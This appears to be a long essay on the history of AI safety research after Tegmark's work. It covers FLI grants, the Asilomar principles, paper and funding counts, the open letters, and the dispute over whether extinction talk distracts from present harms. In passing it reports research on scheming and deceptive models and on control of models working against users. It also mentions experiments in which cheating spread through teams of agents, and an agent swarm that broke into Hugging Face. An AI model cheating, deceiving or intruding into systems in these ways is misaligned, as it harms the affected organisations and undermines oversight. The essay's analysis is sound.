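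"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" justifies long-term safety research with the home-insurance comparison that Tegmark later used in *Life 3.0*, but it calls only for "a modest investment". This conclusion is much weaker than the book's, since a risk can justify some investment without being the top priority.

Some people had called the agenda and the worries behind it "anti-AI". Russell and colleagues reply that AI will affect society more as it becomes more capable, that AI researchers have a duty to make the effects good, and that they believe this is possible. The reply is fair, since the agenda contains no proposal to limit AI's capabilities or slow its development. Tegmark's institute could not give quite the same reply today, because in 2023 it called for a pause in training more powerful systems.

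### The first grants

Musk pledged $10 million to the institute in the same month as the letter, saying he agreed with leading AI researchers who had said safety was important. Nearly 300 teams applied for the first round. Kumar (2015) announced 37 winners in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, and they were to share about $7 million over up to three years. (The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives the total as $6.5 million.) Musk's donation covered most of the funding. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded.

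The winning projects covered a wide range of subjects:

- Three teams worked on how machines could learn what people want by observing them.
- MIRI studied how to keep the interests of superintelligent systems in line with human values.
- A group at Carnegie Mellon University worked on AI that explains its decisions.
- Other researchers studied AI's economic effects and human control of weapons.
- Oxford and Cambridge set up a joint centre for research on AI policy.
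- AI Impacts, which later ran the big surveys of AI researchers, looked into when human-level AI might arrive.

A year and a half later, Open Philanthropy published a review of the results. Grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops. The foundation's programme officer thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow. Nine more looked promising and probably would not have happened without the money. Eight other grants went to people in the effective altruism movement who might well have done similar work anyway. The foundation had also become more worried that academics would describe their existing research as safety research to get a grant.

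Many projects received only about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect one graduate student to cost. The institute had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, and the foundation suspected that this drove away some strong applicants and left too few projects on deep learning. The shortage of deep learning projects now looks like the most serious flaw in the first round, because all of today's leading systems use deep learning.

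The review's criticisms are more believable than its praise, because Open Philanthropy had helped to fund the programme it was judging and the institute's staff read the review before publication.

### The Asilomar principles

The institute held its second conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, California, and used it to draw up a list of principles. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers collected ideas from existing reports and surveyed the attendees in advance. Small groups at the meeting then rewrote the principles, sometimes producing several versions of one. In a final survey, attendees voted on every version, and the organisers kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% supported. The near-unanimous support for the list is therefore a result of this selection rule, which excluded any principle that divided the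 attendees.

About 1,200 AI and robotics researchers had signed the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) by the time *Life 3.0* came out. Rose noted in his review that they included the founders of DeepMind and the people who wrote the leading textbook. The principles now have 5,720 signatures in all.

The twentieth principle is the closest to the book's argument. Under it, advanced AI could be a "profound change in the history of life on Earth" and deserves matching care and resources. Under the next principle, efforts against catastrophic and existential risks should be in proportion to their expected impact. Someone who thinks the expected impact is close to zero can accept this without changing anything, which may be why so many people accepted it. Dan Weld, a computer scientist who signed, said the principle against assuming upper limits on AI bothered him. He thought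 it implied that superhuman AI was coming very soon, and that this distracted from more likely problems such as job losses and terrorists using AI.

Other principles would constrain AI companies if anyone enforced them. One is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and another is that self-improving AI should be strictly controlled. The second seemed remote in 2017, but it would be relevant to any company that hands its research over to AI.

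### How many papers there are

The most detailed count of safety research is *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026). It covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted between 2019 and 2026. A language model classified each paper as about AI safety or not, based on its title and abstract.

| Year | Safety papers | Papers accepted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
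| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (two conferences of three) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

A broader count by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, gives a smaller share. It includes almost anything commonly linked to AI safety or security. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 such articles between 2018 and 2023. Annual output roughly quadrupled over that period, but safety was still only about 2% of AI research because the rest of the field was growing too.

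ETO's newest figures run from 2019 to 2024. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with an American author and gives this as 21% of the world total, so there must be about 56,000 altogether. For comparison, ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, or roughly 10% of all AI research. That implies about two million AI articles, and a safety share of

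56,000 ÷ 2,000,000 ≈ 3%.

The rise from 2% to 3% may not be real, because ETO changed its database in between. The share is much lower than at the conferences partly because ETO counts every hospital and factory that publishes on applying AI, while the conferences attract people who develop the methods. The conference figures also include two more years of rapid growth.

Neither count measures how much research addresses Tegmark's problem. The largest group of conference papers, 657 of the 2,328, is on interpretability, or working out what happens inside a model. Another 457 are about training models to behave as intended. Only 34 are about scheming and deception, and 9 are about keeping control of a model that may be working against its users. Interpretability could help with all of these, but much of this research would be useful even if superintelligence never came. The conference count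 also leaves out preprints, workshop papers and company reports, where a lot of safety research appears.

### Money and government institutes

*A genealogy of AI safety*, a history built from a database of events and grants, gives a rough picture of how funding grew. The grants it itemises total about $128 million for 2014 to 2019, $242 million for 2022 and 2023, and $335 million from 2024 to mid-2026. Such totals can be a misleading measure of the amount of research. Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety jumped to $43.2 million in 2017, for instance, but $30 million of that was a single grant to OpenAI.

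These figures greatly understate recent giving. The entries in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $566 million for 2025, some eighty times the institute's whole first round. Those for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, but this is mostly expected spending and probably too high. It includes $1 billion that Coefficient Giving has set aside for catastrophic risks in general, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which by November had not published a list of the grants it was finalising in June. Some money also appears twice, because one funder passes it to another.

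Even the higher figure is small next to spending on AI itself, such as Anthropic's $895 billion in future commitments. (Manifund's table doesn't include what AI companies spend on their own safety research, and nor does it list Tegmark's institute.)

*A genealogy of AI safety* concludes that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, citing $159 million for Britain's AI Safety Institute and $74 million from another British agency. That conclusion probably reflects which grants the paper's database captured. Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving donated $409 million in 2025 alone, which is more than the total of all grants in the database from 2024 to mid-2026.

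Governments have nevertheless become more involved since 2015, when none had an AI safety institute. Britain and the United States announced theirs in 2023, and a year later nine countries and the European Union launched a network of such bodies. Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025, when Britain's became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new names suggest more interest in security and technical standards than in humanity's long-term future, but the British institute still runs a fund of over £27 million for alignment research, with money from companies and charities.

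### How much credit Tegmark deserves

*Life 3.0* came out after the 2015 letter, the first grants and the Asilomar principles, so it can't have caused them. Any case that Tegmark influenced research has to rest mainly on his institute.

The clearest evidence concerns the US National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic research. One of its programme directors contacted Russell partly because of the open letter. According to Open Philanthropy, Russell then pressed for one of the foundation's calls for proposals to include language like that of the institute's grant programme. The effect was modest, but it is one of the few in this history for which there is a record of how it happened.

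The institute was building on earlier work. In 2009 an AAAI panel had recommended research on the behaviour of complex AI systems, though most of its members doubted there would be an intelligence explosion. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014. Musk recommended it on Twitter the following month, five months before his pledge, so he probably didn't need Tegmark to make him worry about AI, though he may have needed the conference and letter as evidence that respected researchers would take the money.

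The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a better explanation for the growth in papers, as 91% of the safety papers in the conference count date from 2024 or later. The laboratories' own programmes explain less of the growth directly. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have authors on at most 10% of the papers, although other researchers could study their models. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026.

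Acknowledgments in papers support the same conclusion. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts 120 papers that credit Open Philanthropy and 8 that credit Tegmark's institute. The comparison is a little unfair to the institute because the count starts in 2019, after most of the first grants had ended.

Early grants can also matter through the people they support. Paul Christiano, who signed the 2015 letter as a graduate student, led one of the first projects on teaching machines what people value. Two years later, he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential method for training AI on human judgements of its behaviour. A version of that method later helped turn language models into useful assistants such as ChatGPT. Nothing shows that the institute's money paid for this work. If it did help, the institute would bear some responsibility for both a standard safety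 technique and ChatGPT, which sped up the AI race the institute now wants to stop.

On this evidence, the institute probably made safety research respectable a few years sooner. Most of the field's later growth would very likely have happened without the institute, once hundreds of millions of people were using AI systems that sometimes behaved in unintended ways.

### From asking for research to asking for limits

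Tegmark argued for early research on the assumption that there was time to do it. Once AGI seemed only years away, the obvious way to get more time was to slow AI down, as the Future of Life Institute has urged since 2023.

| Text | What it asks for | Support | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open letter, January 2015 | More research on robust and beneficial AI | 11,251 signatures | $10 million from Musk and 37 grants |
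| Pause letter, March 2023 | At least six months without training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | 31,810 signatures | No leading laboratory paused |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Global priority for reducing the risk of extinction from AI | Hundreds of researchers and company leaders | Wide attention, but no specific commitment |
| Singapore Consensus, May 2025 | Research on assessing, building and controlling AI systems | More than 100 contributors | A shared agenda without funding of its own |
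| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | 134,015 signatures | No country has imposed a ban |

The pause letter came out eight days after GPT-4. Bengio and Russell signed it, but *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that Musk was almost the only head of an AI company who did. Critics objected that the letter focused on distant dangers at the expense of present harms. Google said in May that it was training its next big model, Gemini, and in July Musk announced his own new AI company.

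Company leaders were far more willing to sign the *Statement on AI Risk*, which came from a different non-profit, the Center for AI Safety. Its single sentence states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, as did Hinton and Bengio. The statement puts much more emphasis on danger than the 2015 letter but calls for no specific action. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England. The statement may have helped bring about the declaration, but Britain had already announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April.

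The 2025 statement on superintelligence is the most demanding of these texts. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, but no head of a leading AI company had signed when it was published. It has many signatures, but they can't be compared with those on the 2015 letter as a measure of expert opinion, because the institute was now appealing to the general public. Company leaders have mostly signed texts that didn't require them to change their plans, so their signatures are poor evidence of what they would give up to reduce the risk.

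The Singapore Consensus is much closer to the 2015 agenda. It came from an April 2025 conference whose participants included researchers from American and Chinese institutions and from leading AI companies. The document divides research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. It also identifies work that rival companies and countries have an interest in sharing. Unlike the 2015 agenda, it is mostly technical and contains little about jobs or the law.

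Tegmark helped to organise the Singapore conference only months before his institute called for a ban on superintelligence. The two positions are compatible, because the ban would end only when scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be safe, and they would need the kind of research the conference proposed to reach that agreement. But the conference's agenda is also useful to people who intend to keep building AI while the research goes on, so company researchers could support it.

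In 2026 the institute has worked mostly on politics and public opinion, and much of that work concerns existing AI. In February, Tegmark responded to an ultimatum from the US Department of War by arguing that safety and basic rights must not depend on a company's internal policy. In March the institute agreed to help Florida's state agencies train crisis counsellors and collect reports of harm from AI companion apps. Later that month it published the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which calls for AI that serves people instead of replacing them.

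The Future of Life Institute has also kept working on autonomous weapons. The 2015 agenda included the question of whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough to ban them. In September 2026, at a forum in New York that the institute co-sponsored with six governments and several other organisations, ministers and UN officials called for talks on a binding treaty to begin in November. The Science Diplomat reported that month that governments had agreed to start drawing up rules but had not decided whether the rules would be binding.

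## Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms: the dispute and the experiments

Some of the sharpest critics of the pause letter were researchers whose work it cited. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had published a well-known paper in 2021 on the dangers of language models, which they called "stochastic parrots" because the models string together likely words without understanding them. (Margaret Mitchell is not Melanie Mitchell, who debated Tegmark in Toronto.) The four researchers accused the letter's supporters of distracting people from harms that AI was already causing. If they are right, Tegmark's campaign has done harm that a count of safety papers leaves out.

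### The charge

In their reply to the letter, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) listed three present harms. Companies exploit workers and take other people's data to make products that enrich a few firms. Synthetic media reproduce old forms of oppression and damage the information everyone relies on. Power is becoming concentrated in very few hands. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. They also wanted to give a say to the people AI already affects, such as migrants at automated borders and workers traumatised by filtering chatbot output.

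They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks on synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them (Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). They called longtermism a dangerous ideology. In their view, Tegmark's institute broadly favours a future in which enhanced posthumans settle space and create trillions of digital people. That description resembles parts of *Life 3.0*, though Tegmark recommends none of the book's twelve outcomes. Margaret Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

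Three months later the journal Nature sided with the critics in an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Its examples of present harm included facial recognition used by autocratic states and opaque algorithms that can wrongly deny people welfare, medical care or asylum. Nature argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries race to build one, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It also objected that a narrow group of executives and technologists were dominating the conversation.

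Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further in a paper summarised in *The TESCREAL Bundle* by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the ideals behind the pursuit of AGI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and argue that the old prejudices survive among people building AGI and that these people use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

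The suspicion predates the pause letter. In 2015 Andrew Ng complained about resources wasted on a phantom. One specialist interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) gave Tegmark's book as an example, saying that its "wonderful stories" make AGI very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

The critics are making four claims, and evidence about one of them may have no bearing on the rest:

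- Talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms.
- It draws money and talent away from research on them.
- It helps AI companies.
- It rests on bad values.

### What reading about extinction did to people's concerns

The best evidence on public attention comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. The researchers balanced the samples for gender and political ideology and preregistered the studies, putting their hypotheses on record in advance.

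Each participant was randomly assigned to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

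Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Study 1 asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome "or be capable of causing" it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up two things, so Study 2 asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how great its impact would be. Study 3 asked all three questions.

The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. P is the probability of seeing a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted figure allows for the number of hypotheses tested, since the researchers had registered 69.

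| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.005 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.005 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
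| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

People who read the headlines thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. Of the seven ratings of immediate harm, six also rose and one fell, though only the rise in Study 1 was clearly more than chance. If concern were a fixed quantity, these ratings should have fallen. In every group of Study 3, people also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

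Only Study 2 found a fall. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, with an adjusted P just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Study 3 found a slight rise. Its unadjusted P of 0.45 implies a margin of error of roughly 0.29 either way, so the result is compatible with anything from a fall of 0.18 to a rise of 0.40, but not with a fall as large as the one in Study 2. Chance does not easily explain the difference between the two results. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one statement per category, whereas those in Study 3 rated all of them. Either difference might be responsible.

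*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post about the study, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". This is too strong. Five headlines are very little exposure, and by 2024 the control group had lived through a year of extinction warnings, so the experiments can't show how that year affected people. Ratings also don't force a choice between dangers. Someone can give every danger nine out of ten, but an editor has one front page and a parliament has a limited number of days. Hoes was more careful in her own summary, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

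Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for foundations and a campaign agency, report that messages about existential risk have not mobilised people for long. They think this is partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't easily relate such a danger to their own lives. Concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. This may be why Tegmark's institute, which focuses on the fate of humanity, devoted part of 2026 to AI companion apps.

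### Legislators and research money

Ministers and legislators heard the warnings. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a philosopher's reply to the Nature editorial, notes that existential risk from AI had reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the lectern of the European Parliament. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio later chaired a working group for the European Commission's code of practice on AI. It is harder to tell whether any of this displaced work on present harms.

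Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the distraction argument premise by premise and found it largely unsupported. Their best example is California, whose governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. They also point to President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job losses. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for Tegmark's institute, which has an obvious interest in the answer.

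They rely partly on *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (Grunewald, 2023), which found that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms had held steady or grown, and that organisations working on AI ethics were still getting money. These findings are useful but don't refute the critics, because interest in every aspect of AI rose after ChatGPT, and research on present harms might have grown faster still if nobody had mentioned extinction.

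The Nature editorial, on the other side of the dispute, has the same problem. It described debates about present harms as starved of oxygen in the same month that the European Parliament approved its version of the AI Act, which would have banned police from using live facial recognition in public places. Legislators were evidently able to think about surveillance while newspapers were giving extinction heavy coverage. But work on that law had begun two years earlier, so its progress isn't a clean test either.

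*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, still treats the question as contested. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible. The review takes the Zurich experiments as evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts individual people from present harms, but leaves open whether it diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

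The critics' claim about research money depends on showing that safety funding would otherwise have gone to research on present harms, which the growth of that funding doesn't establish. This seems unlikely for the largest donor, Coefficient Giving, which also pays for global health. When it funds AI safety, the project that loses out may well be a malaria programme rather than a study of biased hiring software. The claim is more plausible for people's time. A doctoral student who spends five years on deceptive superintelligence isn't spending them on welfare algorithms, and a university that hires a specialist in superintelligence has filled a post that could have gone to someone who studies welfare algorithms.

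A lot of research also applies to both present harms and extinction risk. Interpretability, for example, could help an investigator find out both why a model refuses loans to certain applicants and whether it is secretly planning something harmful.

### Whether fear helps AI companies

Critics describe two opposing ways in which companies could benefit from talk of extinction. Nature says it weakens arguments for regulation, while The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all and there's more to this fear campaign than meets the eye* says it invites regulation that suits the companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that the US government license those it trusts to train AI models. Emad Mostaque, who then ran the rival company Stability AI, said that licences "are a kinda moat". They would protect large companies because smaller rivals can't afford the lawyers.

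A consistent version of the argument would be that fear changes which rules a government considers. A company might welcome licences for future systems while resisting any duty to disclose its training data now. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender make a related complaint in Scientific American, contrasting the industry's warnings about extinction with wrongful arrests, wage theft by algorithm and discrimination in housing. Company leaders mostly signed texts that committed them to nothing, which fits this version fairly well.

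Swoboda and colleagues answer the point about investment well. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, and ChatGPT explains this better than fear does. They also doubt that frightening the public is a sensible strategy for a company that wants to avoid regulation, since the tobacco and energy industries played down their dangers. Nature used almost the same comparison to suggest that something odd was going on when AI executives did the reverse. In 2024 OpenAI employees complained to the US financial regulator that their contracts stopped them from reporting safety risks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company was eager to publicise its dangers.

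The critics have a stronger case about AGI in general than about extinction. Warning that a product may soon outthink everyone on Earth also advertises it. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* mentions an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that reportedly defined AGI as AI able to generate $100 billion in profits. Investors and people afraid of AGI both have to believe it's possible, and Tegmark has spent years arguing that it is, so he may well have helped the companies without meaning to. That is a reason to give the warning carefully, but it has no bearing on whether the warning is true.

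### The values behind the worry

Gebru and Torres are right that some of these ideas share a history, and that people's values affect which futures they see as a loss. Tegmark calls a lifeless universe a waste of space, but many people would disagree.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the journalist Ozy Brennan doubts that the label explains much and objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven sets of beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman, and the worry doesn't depend on longtermism either. Even if every early advocate had held repugnant views, someone would still need to find out whether engineers can control a machine smarter than they are.

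Gebru and Torres's argument about engineering is stronger and doesn't need the history. As Jaiswal (2025) summarises it in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a system meant to do anything at all has no defined use, so nobody can specify what it would have to do to count as safe, or test whether it does. Gebru and Torres want developers to build systems with a clear and limited purpose instead. Tegmark reached much the same recommendation by another route when he began to argue for "tool AI" in place of AGI. The "Stochastic Parrots" reply also insisted that the race to build bigger systems is a choice people make for profit and not a fixed path, a point Tegmark could have made too. The two sides almost entirely agree that AGI should not be built, though they disagree bitterly about why.

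### Shared causes

*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the dispute over the pause letter as an emerging identity conflict between people concerned with existing harms and people concerned with future ones. Many researchers refuse to pick a side. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* rejects the extinction story but also says that dealing with present concerns would reduce longer-term dangers. One of its examples is a nuclear strike system run by flawed and not very intelligent AI.

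Gebru herself signed a 2023 statement on AI harms alongside researchers from Google DeepMind. Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, shared the statement and endorsed a policy group's view that present harms and uncertain future hazards both "warrant urgent attention", according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement against AI harms*.

The two fields do overlap in method. Suppose a company trains a hiring program to match the past decisions of managers who preferred men. The program can meet its requirement perfectly and still discriminate, because the company, like the makers of the dirt-dumping vacuum cleaner, chose the wrong requirement. Someone who learned to detect such mistakes early would be useful in either field. Both problems also arise partly because companies release systems before they understand them.

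But problems with a shared cause may still need different remedies, and some policies conflict outright. Swoboda and his co-authors concede that someone worried about bias might spend the money on cleaning the training data, which someone worried about superintelligence might consider useless.

### Resilience or control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case that concern about extinction conflicts with concern about present harms. They expect AI to change the world roughly as electricity did, over decades and with people still in charge. They worry most about entrenched discrimination, job losses, mass surveillance, a weaker press and concentrated power, all of which come from people using AI for their own ends.

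They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI does terrible harm by pursuing the wrong goal, a "speculative" risk. By this they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it would. The chance of nuclear war is different because it depends on events that haven't happened yet, so more observation would not remove the doubt.

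This distinction is helpful, but it supports more research, not less. Astronomers could dismiss YR4 only because they kept measuring it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and say research funding is an area where compromise is healthy. They want more of the money to go to neglected practical questions, such as how criminals actually use AI. The AI Incident Database, a public record of such cases, depends on what journalists happen to report.

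Narayanan and Kapoor don't think compromise works for policy in general. To contain a superintelligence, governments would want very few organisations to have powerful AI, and might license developers or ban open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation, and think it is close to unenforceable because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also think it would give a few companies more power, and that if thousands of applications ran on one model, a single flaw would expose them all, much as flaws in Windows let worms spread in the 2000s.

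They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks whatever their source. Many of the measures they list would help in any future, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, compulsory reports of accidents, technical experts in government and better defences against hackers. Others are risky, because open models and more competition would spread power if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these cautiously while staying ready to change course. Tegmark's proposed ban is nearly the opposite of the resilience approach.

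Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence about misalignment depends heavily on testing. They argue that a robot that stole paperclips when told to get some quickly would fail its tests long before anyone trusted it with an important decision. Vaid's experiments are a problem for this view, since a test of one agent could easily have missed the cheating that spread through teams. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that better computer security, which they recommend anyway, would also help against rogue agents like the swarm that broke into Hugging Face.

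In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project disputes six of their theses, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without giving it the right goals. If AI is already doubling the pace of research at one company, the claim about slow spread looks weaker than it did in April 2025, though research laboratories adopt AI much faster than hospitals or courts do.

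A review in the legal journal Jotwell notes that the case against drastic intervention doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes, misinformation or lost jobs. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor defended their position again in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, against the view that cyber and biological risks justify restricting what companies may release. They still favoured resilience, but also had to explain why governments have so far been reluctant to pay for it.
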